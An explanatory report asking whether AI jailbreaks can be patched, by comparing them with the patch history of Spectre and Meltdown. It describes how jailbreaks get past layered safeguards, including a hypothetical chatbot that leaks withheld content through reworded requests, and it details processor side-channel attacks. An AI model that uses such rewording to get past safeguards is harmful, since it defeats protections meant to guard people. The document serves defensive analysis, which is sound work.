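# Can jailbreaks be patched? The record of AI safeguards compared with Spectre and Meltdown

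## Speculative execution flaws, jailbreaks and what counts as a fix

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its safeguards should prevent. Developers train their models to refuse requests for things like weapon designs or working cyberattacks, and they put filters around the models. When someone finds an input that gets past these defences, the developer changes them. It is an open question whether such changes can ever eliminate jailbreaks. Computer security offers two precedents with different outcomes, Meltdown and Spectre, two classes of processor flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2018. Chip makers largely designed Meltdown out of later processors, but they have been mitigating Spectre one variant at a time ever since.

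If jailbreaks resemble Meltdown, a developer can hope to find the cause and remove it. If they resemble Spectre, developers will have to keep patching indefinitely, and anyone who relies on the safeguards should plan for the next failure. The question already matters to governments. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic suspended its two newest models for all users after a US export-control order that followed a report of a jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

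### Speculative execution

A processor works much faster than the memory it reads from. When the next step of a program depends on a value that is still on its way from memory, the wait can last several hundred clock cycles (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, *Spectre Attacks*, 2018). The processor therefore guesses which way the program will go, saves a checkpoint of its working state and runs ahead. This is called speculative execution. Once the value arrives, the processor checks the guess. If the guess was right, the work is already done. If it was wrong, the processor restores the checkpoint and has lost about as much time as it would have by waiting. A part of the chip called the branch predictor makes the guess, based on what the program did before.

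*Meltdown and Spectre in three minutes*, from the software company Red Hat, explains the flaws by comparison with a coffee shop. A regular customer has the same drink every morning, so the barista starts making it as soon as she walks in and writes her name on the cup. One day she orders something else. The barista throws away the first cup and makes the new drink, but anyone at the counter could have read the name on the cup.

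When a processor guesses wrong, the abandoned work usually leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The processor restores the program's own values from a checkpoint but doesn't undo the changes to the cache. Cached data takes measurably less time to read, so an attacker can time reads to work out what the abandoned work touched, and from that the secret itself. For decades designers had treated wrong guesses as harmless because the program's final results were still correct.

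### How Spectre and Meltdown differ

In a Spectre attack, the attacker manipulates the processor's guess. The attacker first sends ordinary inputs that train the branch predictor to predict one path through the victim's program, then sends an input for which that path is wrong. The processor follows the path anyway and accesses data that the victim is allowed to read but the attacker is not. In the coffee shop, the attacker would be a stranger who gets the barista used to a false pattern so that a name he wants to see ends up on a cup. The attack doesn't break the hardware's permission rules, because the victim's program reads only memory it is allowed to read.

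Meltdown breaks those rules. When a program asks for memory that belongs to the operating system, the processor should refuse. Affected chips fetched the data while still checking permission, so the next few instructions could use it before the refusal took effect. The processor then discarded the work, but a trace stayed in the cache. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, used this flaw to read operating-system memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second and recover passwords saved in a web browser.

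Spectre and Meltdown leak data through the same sort of trace, but their causes differ. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) classifies attacks by this difference. It describes Spectre as an unintended side effect of an important speed feature, and Meltdown as a failure to enforce a protection boundary. To block Meltdown in hardware, a chip maker need only pass later instructions a dummy value instead of the forbidden data. AMD's processors already did this, and Intel had begun to advertise the same resistance in its newest chips.

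Spectre has no equivalent switch. A processor contains several kinds of predictor that an attacker might steer, and Kocher and colleagues concluded that virtually any observable effect of the abandoned work could leak the secret. Each pairing of a predictor with a trace is a possible variant. According to Randal's 2023 survey, *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, the only approach so far that eliminates them all is to stop speculating. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Meltdown, Spectre chip vulnerabilities*, Paul Kocher called Spectre "not just a single attack" but a new technique for mounting attacks. The discoverers chose the name partly because they expected the flaw to haunt the industry for a long time, according to their website, *Meltdown and Spectre*.

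### The safeguards around a deployed model

Developers of language models also combine safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage, a strategy that the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, safety classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for GPT-6 Astra.

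Safety training changes the model itself, teaching it to decline harmful requests, but it does not necessarily remove the abilities needed to carry them out. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Any dangerous skill Mythos 5 has is therefore also present behind Fable 5's safeguards, where a jailbreak could reach it.

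A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs or outputs and can block either. Anthropic guides its biology classifier with a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, on which content to allow and which to restrict. Access limits restrict who may use a capability. OpenAI, for example, initially limited Astra's advanced security functions to a small set of testers. Offline monitoring looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, so it will not stop the first harmful answer, but it can expose the account behind a series of them.

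All these layers must handle requests that can come from either a defender or an attacker. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, asks for the same help as an attacker. Anthropic notes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authority, but the text of a request seldom proves either. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, which are known as false positives.

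Jailbreaks vary in how far they get past these defences. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin, and a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. Researchers set different thresholds for how wide that range must be, so a claim to have found a universal jailbreak, or to have found none, means little without the threshold.

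Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Calling jailbreaks Spectre-like is a stronger claim, because it means that successive jailbreaks share a cause that the patches leave in place. Ordinary software also always seems to have another bug, but a programmer can usually fix a given bug for good.

### Three results of a patch

When a developer announces a patch for a jailbreak, the patch may do any of three things. It may block one known attack, close a variant so that every attack that works the same way fails, or remove the cause that all the variants share, which is a class fix. A patch that leaves the cause in place is a mitigation, even if it works well.

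A hypothetical bookshop has a chatbot that must never reveal how a novel ends. A customer discovers that it gives the ending away if he asks for it as a crossword clue. The shop installs a filter, sends his message to the chatbot 200 times and gets 200 refusals. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden answer, has dropped from nearly 100 per cent to zero, and the shop announces that its chatbot no longer spoils novels. The next day another customer gets an ending by wording the request a little differently, because the filter blocks only the original message. The shop then broadens the filter to cover requests for crossword clues however people phrase them, which closes that variant. A week later someone asks for the ending as a birthday verse, which the broader filter does not cover.

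The chatbot's material included the endings, and the shop had built it to help with any writing task a customer brought, however odd. Removing the endings would be a class fix because no phrasing could then draw them out, but it would also disappoint customers who had finished a book and wanted to talk about the last chapter.

The shop misread the 200 refusals. They were genuine, but a class fix would have produced the same number, so they could not show whether the shop had removed the cause or only blocked the message. The shop had used a static attack, which is prepared in advance and does not change in response to the target's answers. To tell the difference, it needed an adaptive attack, in which someone who sees the refusals, or knows about the filter, revises the request and tries again.

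Processor makers and their customers faced the same ambiguity. Canella and colleagues found that many Spectre defences obstruct one route by which data leaks but don't address the root cause. Spectre's discoverers said on their website only that software patches could stop specific known exploits. Meltdown's scope was also easy to misjudge. Canella and colleagues demonstrated two more Meltdown-type effects, one of which also worked on AMD chips that people had assumed were immune. A fix for a whole class of attacks therefore depends on correctly identifying which attacks belong to the class. That is harder for jailbreaks, because no one can trace them to a circuit.

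### Five tests

Five questions help to tell the two kinds of flaw apart.

| Test | Spectre-like answer | Meltdown-like answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the flaw come from a feature people want? | Yes. Removing the flaw means giving up much of the feature. | No. The feature works about as well without the flaw. |
| Do new variants keep appearing? | Yes, and they work on products with the latest patches. | They tail off once makers have dealt with the cause. |
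| Do the patches themselves get broken? | Attackers defeat an assumption on which the patch relied. | The patch holds even against people who know how it works. |
| Does each patch carry a lasting cost? | Costs persist, and new patches add to them. | Old products bear the cost, which fades as new ones replace them. |
| Do new product generations inherit the flaw? | Yes, along with the mitigations. | No. The new design needs no special defence. |

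An attack can exploit a valuable feature and still be fixed without removing that feature. Meltdown exploited out-of-order execution, in which a processor starts later instructions while earlier ones are still waiting. Lipp and colleagues judged that switching it off would devastate performance. The fix did not require this, because the leak came from a missing check rather than from out-of-order execution itself. The test should therefore be what would be lost by removing the flaw. For a language model, the valuable features would include its readiness to follow unfamiliar instructions and its knowledge of subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks already allows a higher rating where a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and a patch will take a long time.

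Counts of variants can mislead because they rise with the number of people looking and with how freely those people coin names. Canella and colleagues declined to list several well-known Spectre attacks as separate variants because each applied a known variant in a new setting. Jailbreak counts need the same care, since a new name may refer to a new mechanism or just a rewording. A series of new variants is meaningful evidence only if they work through different mechanisms and succeed against products that already have the earlier patches.

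A broken patch is stronger evidence that a flaw remains unfixed than a new variant is. Every mitigation assumes something about what an attacker can reach or will try, and an attacker who gets round it shows that the assumption is false. Static attacks cannot supply this evidence because they are fixed in advance and not adapted to the mitigation.

Processor patches mostly reduce speed, while safeguards on models produce false positives, interrupt work and narrow access. Some of these drawbacks may ease after launch. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and spent the following weeks rewriting its rules to let more harmless requests through, so a measurement on launch day could overstate the permanent drawbacks. A lasting drawback is also weak evidence by itself, because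 software protection against Meltdown still slows old processors.

The two processor flaws differ most clearly in whether new chips inherit them. According to MIT's *Frequently Asked Questions for Lipp et al.'s "Meltdown"*, recent Intel chips are not vulnerable to Meltdown, while many earlier generations need software defences. AI developers check for inheritance by trying old jailbreaks on new models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such regression testing for Astra, using jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A new model that passes has not regressed on known attacks, but it may still have inherited the weakness that made them possible.

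The five answers may conflict, and they may differ from one layer of safeguards to another. When they conflict, the answers to the questions about features and broken patches should count most, because they bear directly on whether the cause is still there.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The history of processor patches since 2018 shows how a fix for a whole class of flaws and a long series of mitigations each turn out over the years, including measurements of how much they slow processors down. Jailbreak defenses can be compared with this record, but it cannot show that language models will follow either course.

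Theoretical arguments can show that no safeguard of a certain kind stops every jailbreak, if their assumptions fit real systems. They do not show how much skill and time the remaining jailbreaks require, which may matter more to a defender than whether any exist.

Experiments with adaptive attacks are the most direct evidence of whether patches break. A single success proves that a defence can fail, while a failure shows only that these particular attackers did not break it with the time and money they had.

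Repeating tests across model versions can show whether safeguards have improved or worsened, as long as the attacks and the judging stay comparable. The results also depend on which attacks the testers choose. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures safeguards against widely accessible jailbreaks for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A good result means that a developer's safeguards stop jailbreaks already in circulation. This matters for safety because would-be attackers can easily find them, but it doesn't show whether the developer blocked those particular attacks or fixed the whole class they belong to.

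Accounts of fixes show what a developer changed, how quickly, and sometimes how many more false positives came with the change. The developer usually writes the account and decides how much of it to publish. Outsiders often cannot see the original attack, for good reason, so they cannot check whether a close variant still works.

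## The patch history of Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 to 2026

### Meltdown: a software patch, then new chips

In 2017, before Meltdown was public, researchers at Graz University of Technology published a patch that also defended against it. They had designed the patch to stop attackers from learning where the kernel, the core of the operating system, sits in memory. Until then, each program's map of memory had included the kernel's memory, marked as forbidden. The patch removed nearly all of the kernel from that map while an ordinary program was running. This stopped Meltdown because a processor cannot fetch forbidden data ahead of the permission check if it has no address for that data. Lipp and colleagues confirmed the effect and urged everyone to install the patch immediately. Linux adopted it as kernel page-table isolation, and Microsoft and Apple shipped equivalents.

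The patch mitigated the flaw but left the faulty circuit in place, and the processor now had to switch maps every time a program called on the kernel. Intel changed the circuit in later chips, which do not need the patch. Randal reports that chip makers can now prevent Meltdown-type flaws when they design a chip, with a fairly small loss of speed. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, appears to be the only major vendor that has formally proved some generations of its hardware free of the flaw.

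Researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a flaw related to Meltdown, in August 2018 and a group of related leaks from processors' internal buffers in May 2019. Both needed their own patches before Intel built protection into later designs. The first redesign therefore did not fix the whole class of flaws, but each time the repairs began with a software patch and ended with a chip that no longer needed it.

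### Retpoline and its successors

Spectre's discoverers described two main variants. Spectre v1 exploits a conditional branch, where a program chooses between two paths. Programmers protect each vulnerable spot separately, by making the processor wait or by masking the data it handles while speculating. Spectre v2 exploits an indirect branch, a jump whose destination the program looks up as it runs. An attacker who has trained the branch predictor can make the processor speculatively run code almost anywhere, including code that happens to leak secrets. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) traces the defences against v2 from the first to the latest.

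Google developed the first widely used defence, retpoline. It replaces each indirect branch with a return, the instruction that takes a program back to where it called a subroutine. Processors predict returns from a separate short list of recent return addresses. Retpoline puts a harmless address at the top of that list, so a wrong prediction leads only to harmless code. AMD at first recommended a simpler defence, which placed a barrier before each indirect branch to delay the jump, but moved to retpoline after researchers found the barrier insufficient.

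Retpoline depended on returns being safe. Wikner and Razavi (2022) found in *RETBLEED* that under certain conditions processors predict returns the same way as indirect branches. On Intel chips this happened when the list of return addresses ran out. On AMD chips an attacker could plant a false prediction for the return itself. Their attack, Retbleed, read kernel memory on fully patched machines at 219 bytes per second on an Intel Coffee Lake processor and 3.9 kilobytes per second on AMD's Zen 2.

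Intel and AMD then responded differently. Intel turned to Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS), a processor mode that, according to SecurityWeek, prevents software from controlling the predicted targets of indirect branches. Linux later offered call-depth tracking as an alternative on Intel machines. It counts nested subroutine calls and refills the list of return addresses before the list runs out. AMD introduced jmp2ret, which sends every return in the kernel through a single shared return instruction. The kernel clears the predictor's entry for that instruction each time a program calls the kernel.

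In 2023 an attack called Inception defeated jmp2ret. It built on an earlier discovery, Phantom, that a processor can predict a branch where the program has none. Inception used these phantom branches to fill the list of return addresses with an address the attacker chose, while the kernel was already running and jmp2ret had finished its clearing. AMD replaced jmp2ret with Safe RET, which puts a safe address at the top of the list immediately before every return.

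### Isolation in hardware

Newer processors have a defence that keeps predictions learned from ordinary programs separate from those the kernel uses. In the early version, IBRS, the operating system had to trigger this separation at each switch into the kernel. Enhanced IBRS (eIBRS), which Intel introduced around 2019, works automatically, and AMD has an equivalent. If the separation holds, an attacker's program can train the predictor without affecting the kernel.

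Branch History Injection, an attack from 2022, bypassed eIBRS without breaking the separation. The predictor uses both the branch itself and the branch history, a record of recent branches. Ordinary programs could still influence this history, so an attacker could shape it to make the kernel follow one of its own predictions in the wrong place. Experts first thought this practical only where ordinary users could load small programs into the kernel, which Linux now prevents by default. Other researchers then did it without adding any code to the kernel. In response, Intel recommended that older chips clear the history on entering the kernel and that newer ones switch on a hardware feature that isolates it.

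In May 2025, *Training Solo*, a paper from the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that separating a user's training from the kernel's predictions does not help if the attacker can get the kernel to train itself. The attacker makes ordinary requests that cause one piece of kernel code to run, and that code trains the predictor for another piece. Even perfectly implemented isolation would allow this, because the training happens entirely inside the kernel. One version of the attack leaked 1.7 kilobytes per second and worked on Intel's newest processor core.

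The same group found two hardware flaws that broke the separation itself. In both, simple branches with fixed destinations could train the predictions for indirect ones, which designers had assumed was impossible. An attack using one of them leaked data at up to 17 kilobytes per second. Intel published microcode updates for the two flaws and worked with Linux developers to move vulnerable branches to safer positions in memory. It also supplied a new instruction to counter the history-based attacks, which puts a barrier between earlier and later branch history. Programmers have to place the barrier after any code that an attacker could use for training, so they must first know where that code is.

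*Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) broke the separation in a different way. A processor takes time to update its predictor, and it can switch from a user's program to the kernel before an update finishes. For a few nanoseconds, it may then tag the user's training with the kernel's privileges. The attack leaked 5.6 kibibytes per second from an up-to-date Linux system and worked on six generations of Intel processors.

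According to ETH Zurich, Wikner came across the flaw while examining Intel's protections against Retbleed, when he noticed an odd signal that appeared whether they were on or off. In September 2024, Rüegge traced the signal to the delayed updates, and the university and Intel made the flaw public in May 2025. The researchers told SecurityWeek that Intel's defences against Spectre v2 had worked for nearly six years. Earlier attacks had got around the separation during that time, but this one let an attacker plant predictions with kernel privilege from an ordinary program.

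Intel issued a microcode update, which the researchers tested on one generation of chips. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* reported that the update stopped the techniques they had used to detect the flaw. Kaveh Razavi, who leads the group, saw the series of discoveries as a sign of fundamental flaws in the architecture. "The gaps have to be found one by one and then closed," he said. Later in 2025, a Spectre v2 attack called VMScape exposed another gap. It escaped from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that should be sealed off from its host, and stole an encryption key. According to Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape*, the attack's discoverers proposed a fix straight away, and the Linux kernel now includes one.

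### TONTOU: the assumption that most defences shared

Trujillo and Yan, both at MIT, noticed that most Spectre v2 patches, though they look very different, do the same thing before a sensitive branch. They either clean the predictor or isolate any predictions an attacker may have trained into it. Some, including eIBRS and the clearing of branch history, do this once, when the processor enters the kernel. Others, including retpoline and Safe RET, do it just before each branch they protect. In both cases there is a gap between the cleaning and the processor's use of the predictor.

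These defences all depend on attackers being unable to influence the predictor during that gap. That was a reasonable assumption, because only the kernel's own code runs there. In Safe RET the gap is two instructions long, so an engineer can check it by reading it.

The assumption failed because of interrupts. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor stop its current work to handle something else, such as a key press, a network packet or a timer. It can arrive at almost any moment, and Linux lets any user set very precise timers. Designers knew that an interrupt could land in the gap, but they expected at most harmless noise because the code that handles it belongs to the kernel. That code also contains branches that train the predictor, so the predictor is no longer clean when the kernel resumes its earlier work.

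Suppose a cook scrubs a chopping board for a guest with a nut allergy, then answers the doorbell and unpacks a delivery of nuts. She goes back to the board without scrubbing it again, because she has no rule about doing so after an interruption. In the attack, an outsider chooses when the interruption happens.

Trujillo and Yan named this class of attack TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use", and called their own technique Interrupt Injection. They tested it on four processors with all default protections on, and counted how often they could make the processor guess wrong in the way they wanted.

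| Processor | Defence under attack | Share of attempts that caused the wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | Safe RET | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 | Safe RET | 0% |
| Intel Arrow Lake | Hardware isolation of branch history | 0.22% |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Clearing of branch history by software | 0.037% |

Such low rates can be enough, because a program can make many attempts. But a wrong guess is only the first step in stealing data. In the Intel tests, the researchers added suitable branches to the kernel themselves and lengthened the gap. The tests therefore show that the cleaning can fail on Intel chips, but not that an attacker could read secrets from an ordinary system.

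On Zen 2, the researchers built a complete attack against a standard Linux kernel. The attack first had to find the kernel in memory, because Linux puts it in a new location each time it starts. This took about nine minutes and worked in all ten attempts. The attack then read test data at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97 per cent accuracy. At that speed, copying all 16 gigabytes of the machine's memory would take nearly a century, so an attacker has to know where to look. The researchers added a faster search for the file that holds the system's password hashes, the scrambled form in which it stores passwords. The search found the file in five of ten attempts, after 18 minutes on average.

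Safe RET was a defence against Inception, and the new attack ran Inception again inside the gap that Safe RET had left. Trujillo and Yan also classify the original Inception and part of Training Solo as TONTOU attacks. AMD had shortened the gap from a long stretch of kernel code to six bytes by moving from jmp2ret to Safe RET. No defence of this type can eliminate the gap, because cleaning the predictor and using it are separate events.

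The researchers were surprised that the attack caused no wrong guesses on Raptor Lake, an older Intel chip whose protection has the same name as the one they had defeated on Arrow Lake. They suspect that Intel implemented the feature differently in the newer design. If so, the newer chip was weaker against this attack, although a buyer comparing feature lists would have seen no difference.

### How AMD, Intel and Arm responded

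Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel about the attack on February 5, 2026, and Arm on April 21. AMD and Intel both confirmed the behaviour, but only AMD decided to patch it. The Hacker News, a security news site, traced the fix to a Linux kernel change dated June 2 by two AMD engineers. If an interrupt arrives during Safe RET, the kernel now treats the safe sequence as already finished and avoids executing a return straight after the interrupt. In its August 6 bulletin, AMD lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, but describes the problem on Zen 3 and Zen 4 as suggested rather than demonstrated.

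Intel paid the researchers a bounty but told them that no new mitigation was required, because exploitability "depends on many factors". In *TONTOU* (2026), Intel relates the attack to Branch History Injection and to attacks in which the kernel trains itself, and considers existing guidance sufficient for both. It added that it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. Arm told the researchers that the attack was a kind of "passive leakage" that it does not actively protect against. It later said that the behaviour would not give an attacker direct control over the predicted destination and that its existing guidance covered the risk.

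Intel's position has some support, since nobody has demonstrated a complete attack on its chips and an attacker would also need to find suitable leaking code already in the kernel. But Trujillo and Yan point out that earlier studies have found such code, and they told The Hacker News they believe a full attack on Intel is possible. Intel's guidance does not cover interrupts, and Linux's default settings do not stop the technique. In effect, Intel and Arm judged the remaining risk too small to justify another patch.

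A patch for Intel chips would also be harder to design than AMD's. Trujillo and Yan warn that the obvious repair, clearing the branch history again after each interrupt, would probably help the attacker on older chips, because it would leave the history in the same predictable state every time. Judging by its description, the barrier instruction that Intel introduced after Training Solo should work on newer chips. Blocking interrupts while the kernel runs would also close the gap, but it would make the computer much less responsive.

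### Did Meltdown prove tractable and Spectre resistant?

In 2023 Randal argued that Meltdown-type flaws had proved tractable, while Spectre-type flaws had persisted despite countermeasures. She attributed this to the usual Spectre patches, which limit some of the damage from some variants but do not change the underlying design. Even combined, she wrote, the common mitigations covered only a small subset of the variants. She predicted that if the industry continued this way, many generations of hardware would accumulate mitigations and remain vulnerable to both known and future variants.

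| Mitigation | Year | What defeated it | What replaced or reinforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel page-table isolation (against Meltdown) | 2018 | No known attack on the flaw it covers | Redesigned chips |
| AMD's barrier before indirect branches | 2018 | Researchers found it insufficient | Retpoline |
| Retpoline | 2018 | Retbleed (2022) | IBRS or call-depth tracking on Intel, jmp2ret on AMD |
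| eIBRS | About 2019 | Branch History Injection (2022) | Clearing or isolation of branch history |
| eIBRS, with later updates | About 2019 | Branch Privilege Injection (2025) | Microcode update |
| jmp2ret | 2022 | Inception (2023) | Safe RET |
| Clearing or isolation of branch history | 2022 to 2024 | Training Solo (2025) | History barrier, microcode updates, rearranged code |
| Safe RET | 2023 | Interrupt Injection (2026) | Linux kernel patch |

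Evidence since 2023 supports her view of Spectre. Training Solo, Branch Privilege Injection and Interrupt Injection all worked on systems with the latest patches, and each exploited a false assumption behind a patch. Spectre v2 still looks unfixed if the tests are whether new variants appear and whether patches are broken.

The patches were still useful, because a defender who cannot remove a flaw can gain a lot by making it slow and awkward to exploit. Retbleed read 3.9 kilobytes per second from a Zen 2 processor in 2022. In 2026, after two replacement defences, Interrupt Injection read 5.47 bytes per second on the same design, about 700 times slower. The two attacks differ in more than the defences they faced, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Not every attack has become slower, as Training Solo reached 17 kilobytes per second on Intel chips in 2025.

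Randal's contrast also depends on sorting flaws correctly into the two classes, and a later study of microcode has reclassified some of them. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (Mosier, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Intel processors carry out complicated instructions. For each one, the chip runs a small built-in program written in microcode. These programs may contain branches, such as "if the user lacks permission, go to the error routine", and the processor predicts these branches too. Every Intel design tested always predicted that a conditional branch in microcode would not be taken, so in this example the processor would carry on as though the user had permission.

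These microcode flaws are caused by a wrong prediction, as in Spectre, though from outside they look exactly like Meltdown. The processor predicts that there will be no error, whereas in Meltdown it has already hit the error and is slow to act on it. Mosier and colleagues treat the flaws as a third class, which they call μSpectre.

Intel does not publish its microcode, and outsiders have extracted it for only one design, Goldmont, so that was the only Intel microcode the team could read. For other chips, the team inferred what the chip was doing from counts of internal operations. During a division instruction on an older processor, for example, the chip started 61 operations but completed only 49, because it had started the other 12 on a wrong guess and discarded them.

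On some Intel chips, two supposed variants of Meltdown turned out to be μSpectre. One lets a program read protected system registers. The other, Meltdown-BND, gets past an instruction that checks whether a value is within set limits. The team also moved two more flaws, which other researchers had explained differently, into the μSpectre class. It confirmed that Meltdown-MPX, which attacks a newer form of the check that Meltdown-BND gets past, is a Meltdown flaw, so the two checks leaked in the same way for different reasons.

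The original Meltdown keeps its classification, so Randal's main example still holds. Her general rule, that flaws in error handling are tractable and flaws in prediction are not, looks weaker, because the microcode flaws come from wrong predictions yet should be fairly easy to fix. Each is in the built-in program for a particular instruction, which Intel can rewrite. Mosier and colleagues proposed a general remedy that replaces sensitive data with zero whenever the processor has guessed wrong, and Intel could deliver it to existing chips as a microcode update. They modelled it on a repair that Intel had already made to one instruction.

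The number of places a flaw can occur, and whether the maker can list them, may better predict whether it can be fixed. Meltdown came from a particular missing check, and the microcode flaws come from a finite set of small programs Intel controls. Spectre v2 can exploit any suitable branch in any software that handles secrets, through any branch predictor an attacker can influence, and nobody has a complete list of these branches and predictors.

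Canella and colleagues had demonstrated Meltdown-BND on AMD chips, but Mosier and colleagues examined only Intel processors, so it remains unclear which class the AMD version belongs to. Seven years after researchers first described the flaw, experts were still correcting their account of its cause, even though the flaw is in a physical circuit they can measure.

### Use outside the laboratory

Researchers developed all of these attacks, and there is no confirmed case of a criminal or a spy using one. Intel wrote in *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) that it was "not aware of any real-world exploits of transient execution vulnerabilities", a category that includes both Spectre and Meltdown. That doesn't establish that nobody has used them, because the discoverers warned in 2018 that an attack would probably leave no trace in a computer's ordinary logs. Even so, eight years without a known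 case suggests that attackers usually have easier options. They need to run their own code on the victim's machine before any of these attacks can begin, and once they can do that, they can often use an ordinary software bug instead.

The best evidence about real conditions comes from Cloudflare, which runs other people's programs on its servers. Its Workers service puts programs from thousands of customers into a single operating-system process, because starting a separate process for each would be slow. As a result, one customer's program could use a Spectre attack to read another's secrets. In *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), Cloudflare said that "there is no known complete defense against Spectre" and that it aimed to make attacks require too many resources to be feasible.

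By then, researchers had leaked data from Cloudflare Workers at two bits per minute. Cloudflare responded with a monitor that looks for statistical signs of a Spectre attack and moves suspicious programs into their own processes. Its developers concluded that this was statistically as secure as giving every program its own process, at least against the attacks they evaluated.

In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues defeated that monitor on Cloudflare's live service, with the company's cooperation. They stole a login token that they had planted in their own program, and did not touch any customer's data. They leaked up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the earlier rate, at 99.16 per cent accuracy. A 300-byte token would have taken about 20 hours to steal in 2021 and would take a little over three minutes at the new speed.

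The monitor's designers had assumed that an attack would be too slow to steal anything useful in a single run and would stand out from normal activity, but neither was true any longer. The monitor isolated a suspicious program only after its run ended, and the researchers could keep one running for hours. The attack's network traffic also diluted the signal the monitor was meant to detect, so the program resembled an ordinary busy one.

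The attack leaked 12 bits per second under conditions that favoured the attacker. According to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026), the team took its measurements at night, when the processors were between 10 and 25 per cent busy. The attack was slower on busier machines but still worked. Schwarzl and Pedersen (2026) point out in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that an attacker could also find quiet machines by targeting Australian servers during European working hours.

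Schwarzl and Pedersen, who work at Cloudflare and co-wrote the paper, describe the weakness on the company's blog as a limitation in how Cloudflare had implemented the monitor. The paper calls it a fundamental limitation of that approach to detection, which would remain even if the implementation were corrected. Cloudflare seems to have taken this possibility seriously, because besides improving the monitor, it restricted the memory addresses that a program can reach and put each customer's data behind a lock enforced by hardware. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that neither of these added barriers is a complete answer to Spectre. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years.

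### What the public record leaves out

This history includes only what researchers chose to look for and then published. Several specialist groups study Spectre v2, building on each other's tools and often starting with the latest patch, which partly explains the steady flow of new variants. A mitigation that withstands an attack rarely gets its own paper, so successes like Raptor Lake's tend to appear only as side results in studies of something else.

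Vendors also find and fix flaws that outsiders never hear about. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* states that the company mitigated 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, all of which its own researchers had discovered. Mosier and colleagues found what they thought was a new flaw, then learned that Intel had quietly patched it years earlier. A count of published attacks leaves out repairs like these, so it may make patching look less successful than it has been.

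Attacks also enter the public record late. The Cloudflare research dates from 2024 and early 2025 but became public only in August 2026, after the company had changed its defences. Researchers usually wait to publish until vendors have had a chance to respond, so at any time some working attacks on fully patched systems are known only to their discoverers and the companies concerned.

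## Measured costs of hardware mitigations and attempts to remove the cause

Patches against Meltdown and Spectre slow computers down by an amount that depends on the processor and the workload. For some workloads, the slowdown has almost disappeared on newer chips. *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022) compared eight Intel and AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. Behrens's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022), gives the measurements in detail.

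The team ran Linux with its default mitigations, then turned them off one after another to measure how much each one slowed the system. The eight machines differed in many other ways, so the team compared each machine only with itself. It repeated the tests until random variation no longer hid the result.

| Workload | What it mainly exercises | Slowdown from mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| LEBench | Calls to the operating system | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest |
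| Octane 2, in the Firefox browser | JavaScript, the language of web pages | 15% to 25%, with no clear fall on newer chips |
| LEBench inside a virtual machine | A rented cloud server | Within 3% either way on all eight chips |
| Three programs from the PARSEC suite | Heavy calculation | Usually within 0.5%, never more than 2% |

### Why some costs fell and others did not

Most of the fall in overhead on LEBench came from two fixes in hardware. Kernel page-table isolation, the software patch for Meltdown, by itself slowed the two oldest Intel chips, Broadwell and Skylake, by about 10 per cent. On Broadwell, switching memory maps took 206 clock cycles, about four times as long as the instruction that enters the kernel. The other slow patch cleared the processor's internal buffers each time the kernel returned control to a program, which took roughly 500 cycles. Intel's Ice Lake chips need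 neither patch. Behrens found that overhead fell mainly because new chips could do without the slowest mitigations, since the mitigations themselves had not become much faster.

By contrast, the software and hardware defences against Spectre v2 still slowed every processor in the study. Hardware protection did reduce the slowdown. On Cascade Lake, a 2019 Intel server chip, the software defence retpoline added 49 cycles to each indirect branch, while the built-in protection, eIBRS, added no measurable delay.

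Browsers gained least from new chips. About half of the slowdown on Octane 2 came from Firefox's own defences against Spectre v1. Before a web page's program reads an item from a list, Firefox inserts an instruction that replaces the item's position with zero if it lies beyond the end of the list. The processor must then have the list's length before it can fetch the item. Each check takes very little time, but a program may make millions of them, and together they slowed the benchmark by about 4 per cent on most of the processors. Similar checks on the types of objects slowed it by about 6 per cent, and no chip in the study made either kind of check unnecessary.

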